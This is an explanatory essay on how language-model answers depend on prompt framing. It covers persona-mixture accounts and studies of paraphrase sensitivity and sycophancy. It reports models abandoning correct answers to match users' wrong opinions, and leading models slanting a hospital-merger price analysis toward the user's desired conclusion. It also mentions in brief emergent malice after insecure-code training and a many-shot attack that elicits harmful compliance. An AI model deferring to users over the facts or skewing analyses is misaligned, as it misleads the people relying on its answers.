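# Whether a language model's answers can be objective when they depend on the prompt

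## Why a model has no answer apart from a prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them factual questions. The answer depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions the user may not see. People can ask about the same fact in different words and get different answers. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for an answer to be objective, and whether an answer that stays the same across different wordings is more likely to be true.

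The Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses the false claim that it stands east of the river to show how the same claim can appear in questions of very different tone. A neutral question asks the model to check whether the Sphinx is on the east side. A leading question states that this is widely accepted and asks for further evidence. A third version, added here, tells the model to answer as a veteran tour guide when a visitor asks which side of the river the Sphinx is on. Tone, implied opinion and role all belong to the framing, the part of a prompt that can change while the question of fact stays the same. These framings are equivalent because the correct answer under each is that the Sphinx stands west of the Nile.

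If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, the users who most need correcting are the most likely to be misled, because people who already hold a false belief are more likely to ask a leading question. Someone who thinks the Sphinx is on the east bank of the Nile, for example, may ask a question that assumes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rejected 84.0% of false claims when Sathyanathan and colleagues asked neutrally and 58.8% when the request demanded a report confirming the claim. It is hard to say which figure is the model's accuracy, since each depends on both the model and the way it was asked.

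Truthfulness, consistency across framings, and calibration are separate properties. Truthfulness means giving true answers, whereas honesty means saying what one believes. Consistency across framings is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to equivalent versions of a question. A model that always placed the Sphinx on the east bank of the Nile would be perfectly consistent but wrong, because the Sphinx is on the west bank. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct at that confidence. A model that was 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time would be well calibrated, but it would still give users a wrong answer three times in ten.

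### A probability for every continuation

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the core of a language model as a conditional probability distribution: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer. If $x$ is the prompt and the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, then

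$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given", and $x$ appears to its right in every factor. An operator can remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, but which token is most likely still depends on $x$. The distribution also measures how probable a text is, and Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood* that being probable is neither necessary nor sufficient for being true. Improbable things happen every day, and a falsehood that appears often enough in the training text becomes a probable continuation.

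Deleting the instructions to find the model's own answer leaves a shorter prompt, and the answer then depends on defaults. In a chat product, text from the developer that the user doesn't see often comes before the user's first message. Even without that text, the dialogue format marks one stretch of text as the user's and the next as the assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that early assistants were little more than this format: developers gave a model trained only to predict text a dialogue to continue, in one case after fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which made helpful replies the probable continuation. With every instruction gone, the question must still be in some language and some tone. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody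 can use a language model without inducing a perspective, and notes that the choice of language alone influences the cultural values a model expresses.

Averaging over prompts doesn't get around this. The average would be

$$P(y) = \sum_x P(x)\, P(y \mid x),$$

and somebody has to supply $P(x)$, that is, decide how much each prompt counts. An average over the questions that real users type and an average over the questions that a careful researcher writes would be different numbers, and nothing inside the model settles which of them is its real answer.

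It may still seem odd that rewording should matter at all when the meaning stays fixed. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical account of it. Inside the model a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$. To a first approximation, the gap between the log probabilities that they give to the same next token obeys

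$$|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves, and the second is how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are. Liu and Chu found that in an image classifier, the hidden states for pictures of the same class move closer together through most of the layers, which keeps the distance small. In language models, the hidden states for equivalent prompts moved apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

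The distance seems to be part of the cause of the sensitivity to wording, because the sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. The upper bound alone couldn't show this, since a bound can be large when the gap is small. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically moved the model's raw scores more than the question did. All their models had four billion parameters or fewer, and the effects may well differ in size in large commercial systems. But those systems also compute $P(y \mid x)$, so their answers depend on the prompt too.

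### A mixture of speakers

The text that developers use for training comes from a vast number of writers, some careful and some not, and a prompt carries hints about which sort of writer would be at work. One way to express this is to write the model's distribution as a sum over possible speakers $z$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $P(z \mid x)$ is the weight of speaker $z$ under the prompt $x$, and $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that this speaker would answer $y$. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to adopt assigned personas, uses the same split with an integral instead of a sum and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization.

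An invented example shows what the weights can do. Suppose that there are only two speakers, a careful one who gives the right answer 95% of the time and a credulous one who gives it 20% of the time. Under a neutral prompt the careful speaker has a weight of 0.8 and the credulous speaker 0.2, so the chance of a right answer is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80.$$

A leading prompt shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance becomes

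$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.50.$$

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points between the two prompts because the mixture changes, even though each speaker's knowledge stays the same. With a weight of $w$ on the careful speaker, accuracy is $0.20 + 0.75w$, so a prompt that changes only $w$ can put accuracy anywhere between 20% and 95%.

The weights on the two speakers also change during a conversation, because the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. Under the neutral prompt, a wrong answer comes from the careful speaker with probability $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and from the credulous speaker with probability $0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.16$. After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) gives the credulous speaker a weight of $0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8$. The chance of a right answer to a second question of the same kind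 then falls from 80% to 35%. This assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, which a real model may not do, but it shows how one wrong answer could make another more likely.

All of this describes the model's behaviour and doesn't show how the model works internally. Any conditional distribution can be written as a mixture, since the equation holds even with a single speaker who answers exactly as the model does, or with one speaker for each possible answer who always gives that answer. *R²A* likewise treats its split as functional and does not require the model to have separate modules for the two steps. The mixture is informative only when the speakers are few and recognisable, and when a speaker who becomes prominent on one subject stays in character on the next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds this consistency into its definition of a persona as the set of underlying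 characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. On this definition, somebody who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they will write.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up on speakers in this stronger sense. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted text as truthful if it agreed with facts that most experts in the field accept. A simple classifier, given only Alpaca's internal state after the question and before the answer, predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, a standard measure of classifier performance, was about 65%, so the signal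 was weak.

In a second, more striking experiment, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. A model can't learn about climate from the fact that blood type has no influence on personality, so what carried over was presumably something like a speaker's general reliability. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain, because the same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't make Alpaca more truthful.

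### From role play to the Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They wanted people to be able to keep using everyday words such as "thinks" and "wants" without taking them literally. On this view, the hidden text at the start of a chat works like the opening of a script. It introduces a dialogue and describes one of the characters, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such a character would say next. The users' words then add to the description or overwrite it, which changes the part.

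In "Role play with large language models", published in *Nature* in November 2023, Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is better compared to an improviser than to an actor who has studied a role in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its replies. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. The chatbot did not select an object at the start, and each reply only narrowed the range of possible objects. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the same is true of the character the chatbot plays. They find no authentic voice of the model beneath the characters and describe it as "role-play all the way down". They take no position on whether the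 characters exist as separate items inside the network.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which has no access to the web or the date. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, who won in 2018. The answer is false, but a knowledgeable and sincere person would have given it in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model will repeat this kind of error with little variation each time one regenerates the reply, whereas pure invention will vary a good deal.

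Kovač and colleagues proposed a similar picture in the same year but preferred the word "perspective" to "character" because it covers more. A machine-generated log file or a program with thousands of contributors has no character behind it, but a model can still continue either one in the matching style. In what follows, a perspective is a standpoint, with its interests, assumptions and standards, from which someone or something answers a question. The speakers in the mixture are one way to represent perspectives mathematically.

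Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which developers train only to predict text. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers reward accurate and helpful replies and discourage harmful ones. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that the role-play picture largely survives this stage. They credit the idea to Shanahan's group, among others. In their *persona selection model*, training on ordinary text gives the language model a distribution over personas, and post-training updates that distribution. Each post-training example counts as evidence about a character called the Assistant. Personas gain weight if they would have given the rewarded reply and lose weight otherwise.

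This account has testable consequences. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code and found that the models then said, in conversations unrelated to code, that they wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a character who would sabotage code is malicious and would have other malicious traits too. The effect disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, as this explanation predicts, since complying with such a request is no sign of malice.

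The invented speakers show why such training narrows the range of speakers without reducing it to one. Suppose the careful speaker starts with a weight of 0.4 and the credulous one with 0.6. Every training example with a right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the careful speaker by $0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75$. After three examples the careful speaker's weight is 98.6%, and however many follow, it never reaches 100%. A prompt that favours the credulous speaker a hundredfold then brings the careful speaker back to about 42%, close to where training began. Real post-training adjusts billions of parameters in small steps, and Marks and colleagues offer the Bayesian reading as a way of viewing the process. They too conclude that post-training leaves a distribution, which is conditioned further by the text the model is given in use. This is how they explain a well-known attack in which a user fills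 the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests until agreement becomes the likely continuation. They also say that they are unsure how complete their account is.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the internal activity of three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions, and recorded the average activity for each role. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, and it was much the same in all three models. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. To find that default, they ran the questions under four instructions to behave normally and once with no instruction, so giving no instruction was one of five ways they elicited the Assistant.

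They repeated the analysis on the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly identical lines of variation. This suggests that post-training selects a region of a space that already exists in the base model. They write that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to that region. Requests for help with code kept the models near the default, while users who were in emotional distress or pressed the models about their own nature drew them away from it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), on removing unwanted personas, points out that a test under the default prompt may barely reveal a persona that shows strongly under a prompt that calls for it.

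When a model changes roles, its answers to factual questions can change too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which a chatbot promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The model answered 77.8% of yes-or-no questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none correctly after it. Its accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95%. This was one conversation on one topic, and the researchers tested few others, but the pattern fits the idea that the model was playing a role, because it went wrong where its character had views and stayed accurate nearly everywhere else.

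### The argument against objectivity

These observations suggest an argument whose conclusion is much stronger than anything the experiments show:

1. Every answer a model gives depends on a prompt.
2. Every prompt selects a perspective.
3. An objective answer depends on no perspective.
4. So no answer a model gives is objective.

The first premise is secure, since it restates the definition of $P(y \mid x)$. The work of Kovač and colleagues supports the second, though "selects" is a little strong, because a prompt makes some speakers more likely than others and rarely rules out all but one. On many questions, such as the capital of France, almost every speaker would give the same answer, so it hardly matters which of them the prompt favours. The third premise rests on an old ideal of objectivity, a description of the world that depends on no particular standpoint, which the philosopher Thomas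 Nagel called the view from nowhere.

The word "depends" may change meaning between the premises. In the first premise, it means that there is no answer until there is a prompt. In the third, it could mean that the content of the answer varies with the perspective. The first meaning doesn't imply the second, since a function that returns the same value for every input still needs an input. Suppose that both speakers in the invented example were right 95% of the time. Every reply would still come from one of them, under some prompt, but accuracy would be 95% whatever the weights. Defending the conclusion therefore requires showing that objectivity rules out having any standpoint, even one that makes no difference to the answer.

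Anyone who rejects it has a problem too. Suppose instead that both speakers were right only 20% of the time and tended to make the same mistake. The model's answers would depend just as little on the prompt, but four out of five would be false.

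## How far answers move when only the framing changes

To measure how much a model's answers vary with the prompt, researchers ask it a question with a known answer under equivalent framings and compare the replies. The change may be as slight as the punctuation around the answer options or as overt as a sentence saying what the user hopes to hear. Results differ widely between studies, partly because researchers make different changes and measure different things. Average accuracy can stay almost the same while the answers to many individual questions change.

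### Layout and the scoring of replies

The best-known figure for layout comes from Sclar and colleagues, who in 2023 varied only trivial features of a prompt's format, such as spacing and separators. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points. That change occurred in Llama 2 13B, an open model now several generations old. The result fits Liu and Chu's later finding about the influence of templates on small models.

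A swing that large could also come from a faulty measurement. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score replies. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the option labels and ignores what it would write. Another lets the model write but searches the reply for a fixed pattern, so a correct reply in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Either method can give a different score when the layout changes, even if a human reader would see the same answer each time.

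Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions with 12 templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions and the labels on the options, but not the questions. The researchers scored the replies with the usual methods, then had a second language model judge whether each reply matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the second model judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so under some templates the probability method probably wasn't measuring what the model knew.

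The ranking of models also became steadier with the judge. Under the old scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge. With the judge, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so the scorer doesn't have to be a language model.

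The objection also applies to some work on rewording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model write five paraphrases of every question in six multiple-choice tests, then gave the paraphrases to 34 models. Scores fell, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The researchers took each answer from the most probable next token. Six models scored between 22% and 27% on every test, and their scores were almost identical, as would happen if each always picked the same option number. A fall in scores measured this way could reflect a loss of accuracy or a failure to answer in the required form.

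But the human check in Hua and colleagues' study also shows the limits of their argument. Annotators read one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues regard this agreement as high, but on about a quarter of the questions, changing the template still changed whether the model was right, and someone who asks a single question can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

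### Paraphrase

Faghih and colleagues studied this variation within individual questions. They tested 13 models, from the tiny open model Qwen 3 0.6B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and none of the models tested was released in 2026.

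A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a question, so Faghih and colleagues filtered theirs in several steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, with instructions either to restructure the sentence or to adopt a tone such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near copy would test very little. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that each implied the other. Finally, five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filter on 98% of the pairs from TruthfulQA and 92% of those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

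Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so any difference between answers had to come from the wording. For the factual questions, four language models graded each free-text reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. This largely answers the objection about crude scoring, since a correct answer in unusual words still counts as correct.

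Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 percentage points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting grades. The highest figures came from small Qwen 3 models. For GPT-4.1, the share ranged from 7.7% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, to 29.7% on SimpleQA. On the factual questions, some conflicts arose because the model answered some wordings and declined to answer others. Two different wrong answers received the same grade, so they did not count as a conflict.

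The averages stay steady because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all the wordings of a question, 5.8% of the correct answers were no longer correct, and 13.5% of the other answers became correct. In percentage points, the net change was

$$0.237 \times 13.5 - 0.763 \times 5.8 \approx 3.2 - 4.4 = -1.2.$$

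About 7.6% of the questions had changed sides, but the score fell by only 1.2 points.

Three measures separate the average from what happens to each question. Let $p_i$ be the share of the wordings of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, and let $N$ be the number of questions. Then

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad A_{\text{any}} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i > 0\}}{N}, \qquad A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i = 1\}}{N}.$$

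$A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one wording, and $A_{\text{all}}$ is the share that it gets right under every wording. The average always lies between them. Subtracting $A_{\text{all}}$ from $A_{\text{any}}$ leaves the questions with $p_i$ strictly between 0 and 1, which are exactly those where the wording decides whether the model is right. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the reliability gap. Their results on TruthfulQA include the following, in per cent:

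| Model | Original wording | Average | At least one wording | All wordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 47.8 | 15.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 17.8 |

The last two rows suggest that a model answers more consistently when it reasons at length first, although the two rows cover somewhat different sets of questions. Larger Qwen 3 models were also more consistent than smaller ones.

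Faghih and colleagues interpret $A_{\text{any}}$ as a sign of knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to name the capital of France by luck. The argument is weaker for TruthfulQA, where a plain "no" is often correct. Testing more wordings would also tend to widen the gap from both ends, even if the model stayed the same. If a model's answers to nine wordings of a question were independent, a 95% chance of answering each correctly would give it only a 63% chance of getting all nine right, while a 20% chance on each would give it an 87% chance of getting at least one right.

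Faulty paraphrases add up in a similar way. On GSM8K, the human reviewers disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of the pairs. If each problem had eight paraphrases and the faults fell at random, nearly half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5's approval. With this filter, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result about as often as before for Qwen 3 0.6B (18.8%, compared with 17.7%), but about half as often for GPT-4.1-mini (1.4%, compared with 2.7%). So bad paraphrases may have caused a good part of the stronger model's small instability, while most of the weaker model's instability appears to be real.

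### A suggested answer

The paraphrases above were meant to give no hint of which answer the user preferred. When a prompt does give such a hint, models often shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe or want, which is called sycophancy. A question can hint at an answer merely by naming it. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested this effect with cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. One version of the question asks whether this is a courts question, and another whether it is a consumer question. In the multiple-choice test, the correct category for the legal problem is "courts" in both versions. Specialists in each field set the correct answers and approved the wordings.

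Nine open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters answered correctly 55% to 62% of the time when the question named no option. When the question named the correct option, accuracy rose to between 70% and 90%. When it named a wrong one, accuracy was between 48% and 62%, and seven of the nine models did worse than on the neutral question.

The framing affected the larger model less. With the simplest framing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4% when the question named the right option and 34.3% when it named a wrong one, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.3% and 61.0%. The smaller model did better than the larger one when the hint was correct, presumably because it went along with hints more readily. Accuracy changed much less when the prompt gave a reason that pointed towards an option without turning the question into one about that option. The smaller model then scored 83.1%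 when the reason favoured the right option and 76.6% when it favoured a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. But each case had more than 50 such versions, and the models' average accuracy on them was between 52% and 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. Models with accuracy that low would probably get at least one version wrong even if hints had no effect on them. The multiple-choice results are more informative, but the scoring may exaggerate the harm done by a wrong hint. The researchers cut replies off after 16 tokens and required an exact match, so a reply that began by correcting the user could have ended before it named the right option.

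Users can also state their opinion outright. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of doing so, which varied features such as how sure the user was, who held the opinion and how much depended on the answer. The study tested 14 open models, including Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, on about 42,600 short-answer factual questions, mostly trivia and school science. Each model answered every question without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one.

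All 14 models were most accurate when the prompt included a correct opinion and least accurate when it included an incorrect one. The strongest framing presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). When X was wrong, this cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next strongest framing attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points. An opinion that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. It made little difference whether users claimed expertise, said they would be evaluating the reply, or begged the model not to let them down. Within each of those groups of framings, wording changed accuracy by at most two points.

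The largest effect, the 29-point drop with the "we" wording, is also the most doubtful, because someone told that "we" think the answer is X can truthfully reply that we think it is X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may turn the task into continuing a given scenario. If so, the two versions are different questions, and the drop doesn't measure only sycophancy. The expert framing doesn't have this problem, and its 16-point effect is still large.

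Seo and colleagues marked a reply correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. This method can mark a true answer wrong when a question has several. For example, "What kind of creature is a water moccasin?" was among the questions on which models changed their answers most often. Snake, reptile and viper are all correct, but a model that gave the user's term instead of the reference answer was marked wrong. This flaw can't explain the general pattern, because the same models, scored the same way, did better when the user's opinion was correct.

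*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's stated opinion had much less effect on answers about plain facts. It tested six models, including the 2025 commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The user said, for example, that they believed the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or that they don't, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Each belief appeared in a true and a false version, so a model that always answered correctly would agree with the user half the time. The models agreed 49.0% of the time about triangles, 48.1% about gravity and 51.9% about DNA. None of these rates was significantly above half.

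The results changed when the user also asked the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the belief. A truthful model would again give the requested answer half the time, but the models gave it 75% of the time for triangles, 68% for gravity and 63% for DNA. If they always complied when the requested answer was true, then when it was false they still gave it 50% of the time for triangles ($2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$), 36% for gravity and 26% for DNA. A few of the answers about triangles reinterpreted the question by appealing to curved surfaces, on which the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. Giving the models that support it a larger budget for reasoning made no systematic difference.

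The difference in question difficulty can reconcile the two studies. Adas and colleagues used textbook facts that any of their models could answer correctly, whereas Seo and colleagues found that models agreed with wrong opinions most often on the hardest questions. An opinion seems to influence a model's answer more when the model is less certain. An explicit request for one-sided support has a stronger effect and can change answers even on facts the model reliably gets right, which is consistent with what Sathyanathan and colleagues found when users demanded a report confirming a false claim.

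### A preferred conclusion

Users may want a particular result without saying that they believe it. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether such a preference changes how models analyse data. They generated five years of artificial price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built the effect of the mergers into the data, so they knew the right answer. By the end of the period, prices at the merged hospitals had risen by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4.2%. The rise was gradual, so a sound but simple analysis that pooled all the months and departments would find about 2%.

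Fourteen models received the data and could write and run their own code. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted to "determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. The prompts were otherwise identical, with the same data, the same effect to be estimated and the same assumptions needed to estimate it. Allen and Peterson ran each prompt 30 times on most models and 15 times on Google's, which cost more to run. They then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

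In the most accurate models, the prompt that asked for a price rise tended to push the estimate up, and the prompt that asked for no rise pulled it towards zero. The pull towards zero was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the leading models when Allen and Peterson wrote in February 2026. They measured it as the share of the neutral estimate that disappeared. If $\mu_N$ is a model's average estimate under the neutral prompt and $\mu_P$ its average under the prompt that asked for no rise, then

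$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\mu_N - \mu_P}{\mu_N}.$$

A model whose estimate fell from 2% to 0.5% would have a compliance of 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt generally had the highest compliance.

This would be an important exception to the rule that larger or better models are steadier, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the neutral estimate is close to zero, as an accurate estimate should be for three of the six departments. Allen and Peterson also scored each analysis out of nine for sound methods and correct findings. This score doesn't use the ratio, and the best models lost the most points on it too. They suggest that a capable analyst sees more defensible ways to do an analysis and is better at telling what the user wants. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly.

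One could object that "show this effect" is an instruction, and that a helpful assistant should follow it. Allen and Peterson answer that an assistant can present its findings charitably without changing them. Their answer seems right when a model reports a lower number as its estimate of the effect, but it is less clear when a model openly says it chose the analysis that best suits the user's case. Allen and Peterson extracted 18 items from every reply, such as the size of the effect and the methods used, but not whether the model had disclosed such a choice.

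### Irrelevant context

A model's answers can change with parts of the prompt that have no bearing on the question. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT a standard psychological questionnaire about values. They placed material before the questions, such as encyclopedia passages about different kinds of music, or presented the questionnaire in a format such as computer code. The values the model expressed shifted, even though none of these changes implied a view on the questions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old. It also can't show that the answers got worse, because questions about values have no answer key.

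Incidental remarks seem to affect answers to factual questions less. Some of the framings that Seo and colleagues tested added only a comment about the stakes, such as that the reply would be used in a very important project or that the user was just curious. Others mentioned whether the user had already submitted an answer. With the user's opinion held constant, varying these remarks changed accuracy by at most four points. Every version still included the suggested answer, so this doesn't test irrelevant text on its own.

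### Erratic and directed variation

Answers varied in two ways in these experiments. In erratic variation, rewording improves some answers and worsens others, with no consistent direction, as most of the paraphrases did in Faghih and colleagues' work. In directed variation, answers shift towards what the user seems to believe or want. A count of changed answers includes both kinds, so measuring directed variation requires a baseline for how often answers would have changed anyway.

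In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then retold each scenario to stress values favouring the option the model had not chosen, and separately measured the effect of plain paraphrases. The retelling changed 36% to 47% of the decisions, depending on the model, while paraphrase changed 18% to 21.5%. Sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the difference of 15 to 26 percentage points. Describing an option more vividly changed no more decisions than paraphrase did. Many of these dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the extra changes show that the models lean towards the values stressed in the story, but don't show that they made more mistakes.

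Seo and colleagues' factual questions allow a similar comparison where there is a right answer. Averaged over topics, models abandoned a correct answer 19.5% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one. They also did so 4.5% of the time when the user suggested that same correct answer, which can't be due to deference. Models replaced a wrong answer with the right one 52.8% of the time when the user suggested the right one, and 9.6% when the user suggested a wrong one. The smaller figure in each pair is a rough estimate of how often answers change without being led, and the difference is a rough measure of how much they lean toward the user's suggestion.

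The distinction matters because averaging over framings reduces erratic variation but leaves a consistent lean in place. Suppose that a model estimates a quantity whose true value is $\theta$. Leaving aside any error that it makes under every framing, let each of $n$ prompts carry the same lean $b$ and let prompt $j$ add an erratic error $e_j$ that is zero on average. The mean of the estimates is then

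$$\bar{\theta} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j.$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero if the errors are independent, but $b$ stays the same size. For example, when Allen and Peterson ran a single prompt repeatedly, averaging 30 analyses removed most of the random differences between runs, but the average still moved towards the conclusion the user wanted.

With yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer across several wordings can make a bias worse if all the wordings share it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly under each neutral wording, independently of the others. The majority answer across nine wordings is then right 90% of the time. If all nine wordings include the user's mistaken opinion, and this lowers the chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single wording.

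In practice, voting helps less than one would expect from the first of these figures, because a model's errors under different wordings are not independent. Kim and colleagues found that errors clustered heavily in particular cases. In the experiments of Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 89.7% of the GSM8K wordings correctly on average. Majority voting raised this to 93.6%, slightly below the 94.0% it scored on the original problems. On TruthfulQA, voting raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 75.1%, again slightly below its score on the original wording.

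Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a SimpleQA question and then answer it with those paraphrases in context. The share of correct answers rose in six of seven models. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

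A lean toward the user's preferred answer can be tested with two prompts that suggest opposite answers. If the two suggestions shift the model's answers equally, averaging those answers cancels the effect. The shifts are often unequal, however. In the hospital experiment, the leading models shifted their answers especially far in response to the prompt that asked for no price rise, so the average across the two slanted prompts could still fall below the neutral estimate. Paired prompts are therefore more reliable for detecting a lean than for removing it. Different answers to the two prompts show that the user's preference is affecting the result, even when nobody knows the right answer.

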